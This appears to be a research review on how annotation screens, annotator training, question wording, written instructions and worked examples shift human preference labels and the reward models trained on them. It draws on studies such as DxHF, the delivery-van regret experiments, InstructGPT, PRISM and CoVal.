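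The DxHF study counted an answer as correct if it matched the label in HH-RLHF, a public set of comparisons that Anthropic collected from crowd workers. Shi and colleagues describe these labels as the most popular votes, but de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) point out in *Tracing How Annotators Think* that each item had only one annotator. Accuracy in the DxHF study therefore means agreement with one crowd worker who had used an ordinary screen. De Langis and colleagues' own participants, who used no aid like the one in the DxHF study, matched the HH-RLHF label 59% of the time.

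Higher agreement with the original worker is still informative, because DxHF can't have influenced that worker's label. DxHF may have reduced careless mistakes. It may also have drawn participants' attention to whatever the original worker cared about.

Shi and colleagues used only ten pairs, which is a more serious limitation. They excluded short answers, answers of very different lengths and subjects that required specialist knowledge. The gain of 4.7 points amounts to about 38 of the 800 judgments made with DxHF. A large benefit on two or three pairs and none on the rest could produce that gain, so the study can't show how well DxHF would work on new pairs.

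A follow-up study with 36 people removed one feature at a time. Accuracy was 66.7% with the full design, 65.7% without the links and about 63% without the grey shading. Each version received only 108 judgments, so removing the links made a difference of about one correct judgment, and removing the shading about four.

Shi and colleagues acknowledge that DxHF might introduce its own bias, because a language model picks what to emphasise. They also say it suits factual comparisons better than judgments of tone, style or coherence. An annotator who works through a list of claims could easily give less weight to warmth, which no single claim contains. One participant warned that people might analyse the pieces without reading the text as a whole. Shi and colleagues measured only labels and did not report whether DxHF favoured any particular kind of answer.

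### Highlighting before choosing

Annotators can also break up the text themselves. In CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, four people read pairs of long answers, highlighted passages they liked or disliked, ticked reasons from a list, and then chose the better answer. This took 455 seconds per pair, compared with 419 seconds for choosing alone.

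These annotators marked 1,303 disliked passages and only 145 liked ones, so they spent most of their effort on faults before choosing an answer. This could have led them to prefer a dull answer with few mistakes over a more useful one with several. But CH-Wang and colleagues report no test of whether highlighting changed the choice, so this is a guess.

The team instead tested a different use of the highlights. A language model rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, and each rewrite became the preferred answer in a new training pair. The team then trained a language model directly on these pairs, without a reward model. Based on human judges' comparisons, this model had an Elo rating of 1634, against 1465 for a model trained on choices between the original answers. With that gap, the first model would be expected to win about 73% of comparisons with the second.

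The rewritten answers gave the model examples it would not otherwise have seen. The improvement is therefore evidence that targeted rewriting helps, but it can't show that highlighting produces better choices. The choices in the dataset also came after highlighting, so they can't serve as an unguided baseline.

The closest randomised evidence from human labels that an annotation screen can affect trained models comes from research on hate speech. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) randomly assigned annotators to five versions of an annotation tool and fine-tuned BERT, a small language model, on the labels from each. The versions produced considerably different shares of hateful and offensive labels, and the resulting models differed in both performance and predictions. BERT was trained as a text classifier, not a reward model, but the experiment did test how differences in collecting human labels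 affected the trained models, which the DxHF study did not do.

### What annotators skip

De Langis and colleagues studied how people read before they choose. Their screen blurred all the text except the part under the mouse cursor, so the software could record what each person read and for how long. They recruited 300 people to judge 1,000 HH-RLHF pairs, three people per pair.

Participants often decided before they had finished reading. They skipped an average of 21.7 words in the answer they rejected and 15.6 in the one they chose, mostly towards the end. They reread some text in 54% of trials, and were more likely to reread the answer they eventually chose (38.4% of trials) than the one they rejected (25.4%). It is unclear whether people stopped reading an answer because it was poor, or rejected it because they never reached its best part.

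Chatbots often put caveats, sources and advice to consult a professional near the end of an answer. If annotators tend to skip the end, their labels may show little about whether they value this material. Hiding the end behind a "show more" link would probably make this worse.

Agreement figures may not reveal how much text annotators skipped, because those who agreed with each other had read almost the same proportion as those who disagreed. Annotators who agreed reread more often, while those who disagreed moved back and forth between the two answers more often. De Langis and colleagues did not train a reward model, so they could not test whether skipped endings affected its scores. Using the mouse to record reading may also have changed how participants read, since some complained that it slowed them down.

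### Position and order

The software in the mouse-tracking study put the two answers on the left or right at random, which let the researchers check whether people favoured one side. They found no sign of it (p = 0.593). With nearly 3,000 judgments, the test would probably have detected a split as uneven as 53 to 47.

An imbalance of about that size appears in HelpSteer2-Preference, where annotators preferred the second answer in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that people may favour whatever they read last, or that stronger models may have written more of the second answers. The helpfulness scores also favoured the second answer, by 39.3% to 33.9%, but that fits both explanations. If the team had placed the answers at random, differences in model quality could not have produced this imbalance.

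The null result from the mouse-tracking study makes a strong habit of this kind less likely, but it doesn't rule one out on other screens. People who have to uncover each word may read the two sides more evenly than people who skim an ordinary page. Drawing partly on research into recommender systems, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists further risks, including fatigue, the order of questions within a session and a tendency to favour the first or last item. These are good reasons to randomise the order of pairs, but the survey doesn't estimate how much they change preference labels.

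### Which answers reach the screen

A protocol can also limit what annotators can express without affecting how they judge any given pair. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who tells a chatbot they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If every answer on the screen is secular, annotators who want the religious reply cannot show it.

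The researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to measure how much preferences vary. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four answers to each. The researchers hand-picked three of the answers to contrast in values, and the fourth was a Llama model's default answer. The analysis used two dimensions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression.

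People in all five countries varied widely on both dimensions. The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models. Almost all of the models' English answers were secular and self-expressive, and the range of values in them covered only 41% of people's preference scores.

This matters for data collection because teams usually generate the answers on a screen independently, often from the same model. Adding randomness to the choice of words did not reliably produce more variety in values. The remedy Zhang and colleagues propose is to have one model write all four answers together, with an instruction to make them "represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because the presence of one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. It greatly increased the share of four-answer sets with at least one answer of the rarer kinds:

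| Value expressed by at least one answer | Independent sampling | Negatively correlated sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 15% | 60% |
| Survival | 30% | 53% |

The researchers next tested whether models could learn these values from the different sets of answers. They used prompts from PRISM and had GPT-4o label the answers, always favouring a chosen value such as tradition. Fine-tuning on independently sampled answers had little effect, and the models beat their original versions only about half the time. With negatively correlated answers, the win rate rose to around 70–90%. One model that wrote varied answers was more useful for this purpose than 21 models sampled independently.

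No people supplied labels in this experiment, and the team trained no separate reward model. GPT-4o also judged the results, so the win rates measure whether a model could learn GPT-4o's version of each value, not human satisfaction. The same problem should affect reward models, which learn from differences between the answers. Collecting more labels on the same secular answers would not help.

Zhang and colleagues used the method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators. At the start of each conversation, annotators saw three answers written for variety and one default answer. This also guides the feedback, since the instruction to the model determines which differences people can judge. Answers chosen to contrast in values won't necessarily differ much in accuracy or clarity, so a lab that wants to learn how people weigh those qualities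 would need to vary them too.

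## What happened when annotators were trained or asked a different question?

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues randomly assigned people to different kinds of guidance and trained a reward model on each group's labels. Other experiments on annotation screens usually examine only the labels. The first version of the Hatgis-Kessell paper, from January 2025, reported three studies, and the version published in 2026 adds two follow-ups.

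Participants judged a delivery van in a simple grid game. Each move subtracts 1 for fuel, or 2 on brick. Coins add 1, roadblocks subtract 1, reaching the destination adds 50 and hitting a sheep subtracts 50. Participants learned these values and practised driving, then compared pairs of short paths, mostly three moves long. The reward model had to infer the values from the labels. Because the researchers knew the true reward, they could check whether people were following a particular rule and whether a van trained on the learned reward drove well, neither of which can be checked for chatbot answers.

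### Outcomes or decisions

Someone comparing two paths can judge what the van earned or how well it drove. Each approach corresponds to a different preference model.

Most RLHF research on tasks with many steps assumes that people judge a path by its partial return, the sum of the rewards along it. Partial return doesn't account for where the van ends up.

Regret is the amount by which a path falls short of the best possible driving. Write V(s) for the most the van can expect to earn from position s onwards. In a world without chance,

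regret = V(start) − [partial return + V(end)]

Perfect driving has a regret of 0. A third measure, the change in expected return, rearranges the same terms:

change in expected return = [partial return + V(end)] − V(start)

Without chance, this is just regret with the sign reversed, so it predicts the same choices.

Suppose the van starts 5 moves from the goal, and the rewards are −1 for each move, 1 for a coin and 50 for the goal. It does best by driving straight to the goal, so V(start) is 50 − 5 = 45. Path A goes off to collect two coins, while path B heads for the goal.

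| | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
| Moves and coins | 3 moves, 2 coins | 3 moves, no coins |
| Partial return | −1 | −3 |
| Distance from the goal at the end | 6 moves | 2 moves |
| V(end) | 44 | 48 |
| Regret | 45 − (−1 + 44) = 2 | 45 − (−3 + 48) = 0 |

All three preference models apply the logistic function to the difference between the paths' scores, as the Bradley–Terry model does. A leads by 2 on partial return, which gives an 88% chance that a person prefers A, but trails by 2 on regret, which gives a 12% chance. The person values coins, fuel and deliveries the same in both cases.

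A reward model fitted with the wrong rule for how people choose can learn the wrong rewards from their labels. Someone who judges by regret will usually choose B. A model fitted as if people judge by partial return can account for that choice only through what happened along the two paths, so it may underestimate the value of coins.

Without guidance, people seem to lean towards regret. For *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) collected 1,812 labels from 50 people in the same game. Regret predicted the labels with an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. Regret typically gave the label people chose a probability of about 57%, and partial return about 54%, so neither formula describes people closely. The researchers suspected that training or the interface could push people towards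 either rule, and the later experiments tested this.

### Numbers on the screen

In the first experiment, 39 people saw each path's partial return while they compared paths, 43 saw its regret, and 42 saw neither. Partial return was labeled "score" and regret was labeled "opportunity cost". Nobody told participants to use these numbers, and all three groups answered the same question, "Which shows better behavior?"

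Later experiments trained people to follow a rule or changed the question they were asked. The table shows the share of labels that matched each rule's choice in all the experiments that used a world without chance.

| Guidance | Match with partial return: control arm | Guided arm | Match with regret: control arm | Guided arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers on the screen | 48.6% | 75.3% | 55.9% | 75.8% |
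| Training | 53.7% | 75.5% | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a new task | 60.0% | 86.3% | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| A different question | 54.8% | 65.2% | 69.9% | 68.7% |

All four shifts towards partial return were statistically significant. Only the first two shifts towards regret were.

The on-screen numbers had a large effect even though participants were free to ignore them. This is only a proof of concept, because showing the correct return or regret requires already knowing the true reward, and then there is no need to learn it from labels.

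To test the effect on learned rewards, the researchers split each arm's labels into training sets of various sizes and fitted a reward model to each set. They then calculated the best driving under each learned reward and scored it by the true reward, on a scale where random driving gets 0 and perfect driving gets 1. They counted scores above 0.9 as near-optimal. Guided labels led to near-optimal driving more often than control labels did, except at the largest training-set size for partial return, where the two were equal.

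### Training with practice and feedback

The second experiment used guidance that a lab could give in practice. It had three arms of 10 people, and each arm labelled the same 500 pairs, 50 per person.

In the partial-return arm, participants learned to calculate a path's "score so far" and practised on three paths with feedback. They then compared six pairs of paths without guidance. The researchers next told them to choose by score so far, took them through a worked example and gave feedback on six more pairs. They then warned participants not to favour a path just because the van looked likely to earn more later, and gave feedback on a last six pairs. The regret arm followed the same steps using the "biggest possible final score", which is partial return plus V(end). This score ranks paths by regret when they start in the same place, as the two paths in each pair did.

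Annotators got no feedback during the real labelling, but those in the trained arms saw a different question from those in the control arm. The control question was "Which path do you prefer?", while the partial-return question was "which path has the highest score so far?", which is about score rather than preference. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of training from the effect of repeating the rule with every pair.

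Participants' own ratings suggest that the result partly reflects compliance, since many people trained on partial return followed the rule while only partly agreeing with it. On a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), that group's average agreement with the rule was 4.2, compared with 6.3 for people trained on regret.

Partial-return training made participants' labels fit the regret model worse than the control labels did, so participants had learned to judge differently. If training had only helped them understand the game, their labels should have fitted both preference models better.

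### Closer to the formula, further from the goal

Regret training improved the learned rewards. Partial-return training made them worse, even though its labels fitted the assumed formula much better than the control labels did. Rewards learned from its labels produced near-optimal driving less often than those learned from the control labels. The researchers conclude that all the training interventions improved the learned rewards, but their summary table marks partial-return training as a failure.

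Their explanation starts from a known weakness of partial return. Adding 2 to the reward for every move in the example above raises path A's partial return to 5 and path B's to 3. The difference is still 2, so the chance of choosing A is still 88%, and no number of labels on such pairs can distinguish the new reward from the old one. But the new reward gives the van 1 for each ordinary move, so the van gets the most reward by driving around forever and never delivering anything.

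Pairs in which one path finishes early can resolve this, because the extra 2 then applies to a different number of moves in each path. Knox and colleagues had to add such pairs by hand in their 2022 study. Without them, the partial-return learner drove worse than a van moving at random. For the training experiment, the researchers chose moves at random to make data collection more realistic, and only 72 of the 500 pairs had a path that ended early.

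To test this explanation, they added 50 artificial pairs in which one path reached the goal early, and labeled them with the partial-return formula. The partial-return learner then reached near-optimal driving more often with each arm's data and at every training size. The regret learner, which doesn't have this weakness, performed about as well as before. So the lack of such pairs was at least part of the problem.

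The pairs can't fully explain the result, because the control group labelled the same ones and did better. A likely reason is that untrained people give some weight to where the van ends up, and the training taught annotators to ignore it.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, worked out what happens when people judge by regret and the learner wrongly assumes partial return. The learner approximately learns the "optimal advantage", which is 0 for the best available move and negative for any other. In the example, a move towards the goal scores 0, and a move away scores −2, one for the fuel and one for the extra distance. A van that follows these scores goes to the goal, so the mistake can be fairly harmless, but small errors in the learned scores can make driving in circles or ending the trip too soon score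 higher than going to the goal.

This would explain another result of the training experiment, in which the partial-return learner did well on labels from people trained to use regret. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest this explanation but did not test it. If it is right, the learner got more information about how to reach the goal from labels that violated its assumption than from labels that fit it.

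In the on-screen experiment, pairs with an early finish also made up about 46% of the data in the partial-return arm and 41% in the regret arm, but only 21% in the control arm. Some of the improvement in learned rewards may therefore come from the pairs people judged rather than the numbers they saw.

### Taking the rule to a new task

Labs usually want trained annotators to apply what they learned to new material. In the first follow-up, again with 10 people per arm, participants trained on the van and then judged a spaceship travelling to Earth. Each move now lowered the score by 5, each asteroid field lowered it by 15 and each gold nugget raised it by 3.

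Annotators trained on partial return gave labels that matched the partial-return rule 86.3% of the time, compared with 60.0% in the control arm. The appendix gives p = 0.049 for this difference, while the summary table gives p < 0.01. The appendix value is far too large for a 26-point gap with nearly 500 labels per arm. Regret training had no detectable effect on the labels.

The researchers attribute this to fatigue. People trained on regret rated the difficulty of staying focused at 2.4 out of 7, compared with 1.2 for those trained on partial return, and felt less able to calculate the quantity they had been taught. But 2.4 is near the "very easy" end of the scale. Training on regret also had less room to increase agreement, because 72.9% of the control labels already matched regret.

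The learned rewards improved in both arms, even the one where training had not shifted the labels. The training may have changed labels in a way that the match with regret doesn't capture, or one group of ten people may have produced labels that led to a better reward model by chance. The study can't rule out chance, because the researchers judged reward learning by comparing curves on a graph and ran no significance tests. They repeated each split of the data with 10 random seeds, but this only reshuffles labels from the same people.

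### Changing only the question

Training takes time, and participants needed about twice as long to finish when they had to learn a rule. A new question costs almost nothing. In the third experiment, three arms of nine people received identical preparation and saw different questions:

- Control: "Which path do you prefer?"
- Partial return: "Which path has better immediate outcomes?"
- Regret: "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

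The researchers proposed the wordings themselves and picked the winners by a ranked vote. One losing option was to ask which path an expert would be more likely to take.

Asking about immediate outcomes raised the match with partial return by about 10 points (p < 0.05). Asking about decision-making barely changed the fit with regret. The loss fell slightly, but the share of matching labels also fell, from 69.9% to 68.7%. People already leaned towards regret, so they may have been doing what the question asked before they saw it.

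Reward learning improved under both new questions. It improved under the partial-return question even though that experiment had the same shortage of informative pairs as the training experiment. One possible reason is that the question influenced people less than training did. Their labels still reflected how promising the van's final position was, so the learner may have kept information that training had removed. The regret question, like the new task, improved reward learning without clearly shifting the labels, which makes it harder to credit either improvement to closer agreement with the formula.

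### A question that moved people towards the wrong model

In the last experiment, the researchers added tunnels to the map, each of which sends the van to another tunnel chosen at random. Entering one makes sense only when the van is far from the goal.

With luck involved, regret has to judge each move before its outcome is known. Write Q(s, a) for the total the van can expect if it makes move a from position s and drives as well as possible afterwards. Then

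regret = sum over the moves of [V(s) − Q(s, a)]

The change in expected return still uses the position where the van actually ended up, so it gives credit for good luck.

Suppose a van is 4 moves from the goal, where V is 46. A free tunnel is equally likely to take it to a spot 1 move from the goal (V = 49) or 21 moves away (V = 29). The average is 39, so entering the tunnel has a regret of 7 wherever the van comes out. If it comes out near the goal, its change in expected return is 49 − 46 = 3. An ordinary move towards the goal scores 0 on both measures. Someone judging by the change in expected return would choose the lucky tunnel trip over the ordinary move 95% of the time, while someone judging by regret would choose it about 0.1% of the time.

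The experiment had 10 people per arm. The control and regret questions stayed the same. A third arm was asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?", which was meant to encourage people to judge by the change in expected return.

| Intended rule | Match in control arm | Match in guided arm | Effect on learned rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in expected return | 67.8% | 69.4% | Better |
| Regret | 65.9% | 61.2% | Better with large training sets, equal or worse with small ones |

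Neither intended shift was significant, but the "start with" question made labels fit regret significantly better (p < 0.05 in the main text, p < 0.01 in the appendix). Perhaps "to start with" led people to think about the choice at the beginning of the path, before it was clear where the path led.

The researchers had not predicted this effect, and with so many comparisons, one may well be significant by chance. Still, the labels suggest that participants may have understood the wording differently than the researchers intended, which is a practical risk. A check for only the intended shift would have missed this effect.

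### Nine or ten people per arm

The significance tests assume that labels are independent, but labels from the same person tend to be similar, and the experiments on training and question wording had only nine or ten people per arm. If the correlation between one person's labels were just 0.05 (a hypothetical figure), 450 labels from nine people would carry about as much information as 450 / (1 + 49 × 0.05) ≈ 130 independent labels.

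With samples that small, the 10-point effect of the "immediate outcomes" question and the 7-point gain from regret training would no longer reach the usual 5% threshold. The 22-point effect of partial-return training would remain clear. The evidence that explicit training can change labels is therefore much stronger than the evidence that rewording one question can.

Exclusions add another uncertainty. The researchers replaced participants who failed a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep. In the training experiment, this removed 9 of 19 people from each of the control and partial-return arms, but only 1 of 11 from the regret arm. Regret training may have taught the game better, but whatever the cause, the arms no longer contained similarly selected people. In the question experiment, the researchers excluded 33 of 60 participants and ended up with nine per arm because they couldn't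 find a tenth regret-arm participant who passed.

Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, avoided the problem of repeated labels by averaging each person's answers before testing. They studied a different kind of guidance. Regret is calculated as if the driver will do everything right from now on, but annotators may judge a path by how well they expect this particular driver to handle it. For example, a short cut along a cliff is a good choice only if the driver can keep the car on the road.

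Before comparing clips of a simulated self-driving car, some participants watched it drive well, some watched it drift and crash, and some watched no video. Each of the 15 pairs showed one clip of faster driving and one of more cautious driving, both legal. With 46 people per group, those who had seen the crash favoured caution more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. The analysis included only answers given with extremely high confidence, and the videos may have affected how confident people were.

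Dandekar and colleagues did not train a reward model on these human labels. With simulated labels, they found that accurate beliefs about the driver usually led to better results. For an agent that acted randomly half the time, labels that accounted for the random actions led to an average return of −7.36, compared with −8.45 for labels that assumed perfect control. So guidance can change labels by changing what people expect of the system, even if their values and way of judging stay the same.

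### From delivery vans to chatbots

In the van experiments, the researchers taught participants what to value. This made the results measurable, but it also removed most of the disagreement and uncertainty that arise when annotators judge chatbot answers. Later work on robots still uses this approach. In the *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) user study, participants learned a robot's four objectives, such as keeping a mug upright, before they compared its movements. Such studies can show that guidance changes how people apply a known reward, but they provide little evidence about people who are still working out what they want.

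Regret is also hard to calculate almost anywhere except on a small grid. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes the calculation as exceedingly difficult in its more realistic tasks, where positions and actions vary continuously. To avoid this calculation, the researchers simulated preferences between whole trajectories instead of short segments. A lab could still ask people to judge decisions intuitively, but would struggle to check whether they had done so.

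For a chatbot that gives one answer and stops, the distinction between these rules disappears. The answer is the whole path, so its partial return is simply its reward, r. Its regret is V − r, where V is the reward of the best possible answer to that prompt. When someone compares answers A and B,

regret(B) − regret(A) = [V − r(B)] − [V − r(A)] = r(A) − r(B)

which is the difference in partial return. Training annotators to use one rule instead of the other should make no difference here. Instructions can still change how they weigh accuracy, warmth or caution, but the van experiments did not test that.

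The rules also lead to different choices in longer conversations. Suppose a tenant asks whether they can end their lease early. One reply gives a general answer, and the other asks which country they live in and what the contract says. The first has the better immediate outcome, but the second may be the better decision. Knox and colleagues (2023) point out that developers of systems such as ChatGPT have typically trained the model to maximise the score of its next reply alone. A model trained this way can learn to ask useful questions only if annotators counted the later benefit in their labels. Telling annotators to judge only what each reply achieves by itself would remove that information, much as partial-return training seems to have done with the van.

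## What do written instructions, examples and background information do to labels on chatbot answers?

Chatbot answers have no fixed values like those in the delivery-van game. When one answer is kinder and the other more accurate, a developer can specify in the instructions which quality matters more or let each annotator decide.

It is hard to say how much written instructions, examples and background information change the labels. Two experiments that randomly assigned people to different conditions come close to testing this, but they used tweets and driving videos. Most of the evidence on chatbot answers comes from comparing projects, or stages of one project, that differed in several ways at once.

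### Following a developer's criteria

The best-documented early example is InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a team of about 40 contractors. OpenAI screened and trained them, gave them detailed written instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room.

To pass the screening, candidates had to judge much as the researchers did. They flagged sensitive text and ranked answers, and OpenAI compared their choices with its researchers' own labels, using a rough cutoff of 75% agreement. It also graded candidates' replies to delicate requests. The pool therefore leaned towards the researchers' judgment before the labelling began, so screening can shift a dataset even if no labeller's views change.

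The published instructions, which OpenAI used for its final evaluations, define "helpful", "truthful" and "harmless" and give examples of each. Some examples concern features that a reward model could easily learn, such as helpful answers not being "overly long or rambling" and asking for clarification when a request is too confusing.

The instructions also rank the three qualities. For most tasks, "being truthful and harmless is more important than being helpful". Labelers should prefer the more helpful answer only if it is much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the task is outside "high stakes" areas such as medical advice. But when the same project collected labels for training, labelers put helpfulness to the user first.

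Ouyang and colleagues say they cared most about truthfulness and harmlessness, but putting these first in training would have meant deciding when the model should refuse a request, which they left to later work. They also worried that a model trained to refuse might turn down innocent requests.

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot how to treat a child's fever, and 100 labelers compare two answers. One is thorough but gets a detail wrong, and the other is accurate but thin. When told to put helpfulness first, 80 labelers choose the thorough answer. When the same labelers are told to put truthfulness first, only 20 do. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the thorough answer's reward minus the other's changes from 1.39 to −1.39. OpenAI used the two rules for different purposes and did not compare them, so the real effect could be much smaller.

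The screened contractors who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. OpenAI also hired a second group from the same vendors without screening them, and did not train on their labels. This held-out group agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, so screening evidently wasn't needed for high agreement. This doesn't show that screening lowers agreement, because OpenAI did not assign people to the groups at random and the groups may have judged different outputs.

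The held-out group also preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 at about the same rate as the training group. Ouyang and colleagues take this as evidence that the model had not merely learned the quirks of the people who trained it. They also divided their labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four and used them to predict the fifth group's labels. Accuracy was 69.6%, slightly below the 72.4% for labelers whose data the reward models had seen.

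Although these tests work well for checking whether a reward model depends on particular individuals, they are poor tests of whether it depends on the instructions. If all five groups had learned to put helpfulness first, a reward model that had learned the same rule would predict the fifth group's labels very well.

### Asking people for their own opinion

Kirk and colleagues gave the 1,500 participants in PRISM no guidelines on what makes a response good. Participants wrote their own prompts and rated responses on a slider that hid the numerical score, to keep earlier scores from anchoring later ones.

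PRISM did guide what people talked about. The researchers asked each participant for two conversations of each of three types:

| Type | What participants could talk about |
|---|---|
| Unguided | Anything ("It is up to you!") |
| Values guided | "something important to you or that represents your values" |
| Controversy guided | "something controversial or where people would disagree" |

The types significantly affected the topics people raised. Participants picked the type themselves before writing each opening prompt, so this was not a randomised experiment. Comparing the types also can't show whether thinking about their values changes how people judge answers, because someone who scores answers about abortion differently from answers about recipes may be reacting to the subject, or to how well chatbots handle it.

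Even in the unguided conversations, participants saw a list of qualities, such as being factual, creative or safe. They rated how important each quality was in an AI model before they began, and after each conversation they rated their favourite model on the same qualities. Nobody told them to use the list when they moved the slider, but it could have brought some of those qualities to mind. If it did, the effect was probably modest, since the importance ratings correlated only weakly with the ratings people gave after real conversations.

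PRISM also instructed the models to keep answers to 50 words or fewer, so that length would not distort the scores. A reward model can therefore learn little from PRISM about how people weigh short answers against long ones.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) gives a rough indication of whether annotators would choose differently if a developer asked them to apply its rules instead of their own taste. About 1,000 people from 19 countries ranked four answers to each prompt "according to their own preference". An AI model then ranked the same answers according to OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time, even though OpenAI had chosen prompts on which the ideal behaviour was debatable.

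If annotators had applied the Model Spec exactly as the AI model did, perhaps one judgment in five would have been different. Some of those differences would be ordinary inconsistency. The rest would be more worrying for a reward model, because the disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Telling annotators to follow the developer's rules might therefore leave most labels unchanged but considerably shift those on a few subjects.

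This is only an estimate of what instructions might do, because OpenAI did not ask a second group of people to apply the Model Spec. Human annotators would interpret it in their own ways. The AI model had also learned from data related to human preferences, which may have made its rankings more like people's.

### Criteria supplied after the choice

After ranking the four answers and explaining their ranking, participants in the same project rated six ready-made criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). They could then add their own. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) released the results in *CoVal* as a dataset of about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts. For a question about whether universal basic income would help the US economy, the condensed list favours citing real trials and setting out both pros and cons.

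Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the supplied criteria "may anchor responses". Suppose a participant ranked an answer first because it sounded friendly. The next page asks about evidence, balance and neutrality, and the participant rates all three highly because they sound sensible. Unless the participant also writes in friendliness, the data will show respectable reasons for the choice but not the real one. This is plausible, since Wu's participants often justified answers they had never chosen.

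Participants ranked the answers before they saw any criteria, so the criteria could not have influenced their first ranking. Later rankings are less protected, because participants judged up to 20 prompts and knew after the first few what sort of criteria to expect. Someone who had repeatedly rated the importance of evidence might start looking for evidence while ranking.

The scoring rule can increase the influence of the supplied criteria. In the full version of the dataset, a criterion that an answer satisfies contributes

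average rating × (number of people who rated it)^(1/4)

When a participant wrote in a criterion, only that participant rated it, so its multiplier is 1. A supplied criterion rated by 17 people, about the average number per prompt, has a multiplier of 17^(1/4), or about 2.03. It therefore counts about twice as much as a written-in criterion with the same average rating. The extra weight makes sense because an average over 17 people is more trustworthy than one person's opinion. But written-in criteria had only one rating each because participants couldn't rate each other's suggestions.

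A follow-up study indicates that the criteria capture something people care about without prompting. It included 297 new people who had seen neither the prompts nor the criteria. When two answers had different CoVal scores, these people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, much like returning participants. The criteria could still overstate how much people value evidence and understate how much they value friendliness, because a skewed list can predict choices better than chance. To measure the anchoring, researchers would need a randomised group that wrote its own criteria before seeing any others.

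### Do annotators copy the worked examples?

Worked examples are meant to explain a task, but people may also copy their pattern. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, using 14 datasets that test language understanding. Crowd workers wrote the questions in these datasets after reading instructions that included sample questions.

The researchers identified the most common phrasing in each set of samples, then searched for it in the questions workers wrote. On average, 72.7% of the samples shared the dominant phrasing, and it appeared in 60.5% of the collected questions. In one dataset about the duration of events, all three samples began with "how long", as did 87.6% of the workers' questions. In another dataset, about 36% of the samples asked for the name of a person or thing, as did close to 60% of the workers' questions.

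The match alone doesn't prove copying, because "how long" is a natural way to ask about duration. So Parmar and colleagues asked ten graduate students to write questions for two of the tasks, with and without samples:

| Task | Dominant phrasing, with samples | Dominant phrasing, without samples |
|---|---|---|
| Duration of events | 68% | 38% |
| Working out who or what a text refers to | 32% | 8% |

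Even without samples, more than a third of the duration questions used "how long", so ordinary English explains part of the original pattern, but the increase is still large. The description of this small test doesn't mention random assignment, and the percentages fit 50 questions per condition, which suggests that the same ten students may have written questions in both conditions. If they saw the samples first, they might have carried the phrasing over or tried to avoid repeating it.

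Longer lists of examples did not reliably help. Workers on one dataset saw 18 examples, 72% of which shared a phrasing, and 85% of the training questions they wrote used that phrasing. Parmar and colleagues suggest giving each annotator a different random selection from a large, varied pool.

The dominant phrasing also affected the trained models. Smaller models trained only on questions with that phrasing scored an average of 55.9 on test questions that shared it and 42.2 on the rest. Larger models had a smaller gap, 54.5 to 50.0. Because most test questions had come from the same instructions, an overall score would have overstated these models' ability.

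Annotators who compare two chatbot answers have no phrasing to copy from solved examples, but they might copy a reason for preferring one answer. If the winning answer in every solved pair recommends seeing a professional, annotators could conclude that the developer wants such advice, even if the example was meant to illustrate accuracy. A reward model that learned this preference would then score better on a test set labelled by annotators who saw the same examples. Parmar and colleagues' results make the risk plausible, but their percentages can't be applied here because choosing an answer differs too much from writing one.

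### The same definitions, different labels

Survey researchers have known for decades that small changes in wording affect answers. In one well-known comparison, they ask some people whether the government should "forbid" cigarette advertisements and others whether it should "allow" them. Questions about opinions are more sensitive to such changes than questions about facts.

*Annotation Sensitivity* helps show whether careful definitions are enough to give annotators a shared understanding of a question. All 917 annotators read the same tutorial, which defined hate speech and offensive language and gave examples, and they could return to the definitions at any time. The five randomised versions of the task covered the same 3,000 tweets and differed only in how the task was arranged.

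| Arrangement | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both categories on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| For each tweet, hate speech and then offensive language | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| For each tweet, offensive language and then hate speech | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

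Even with shared definitions, results differed by about seven percentage points in each category. Annotators applied each label least often when they ticked boxes on a single screen. When they went through all their tweets twice, once for each label, they applied the second label less often than the group that had started with it. The researchers suggest that tiredness may have lowered the quality of the second round.

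The differences in labels partly carried over to the models trained on them. Four of the five models, each trained on labels from one arrangement, made very similar predictions about offensive language (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.86 to 0.90). Predictions from the model trained on single-screen labels matched the other four less closely (0.68 to 0.75). But models did not score higher on test labels from their own arrangement than on labels from the others, so a lab could not have detected the effect by comparing these scores.

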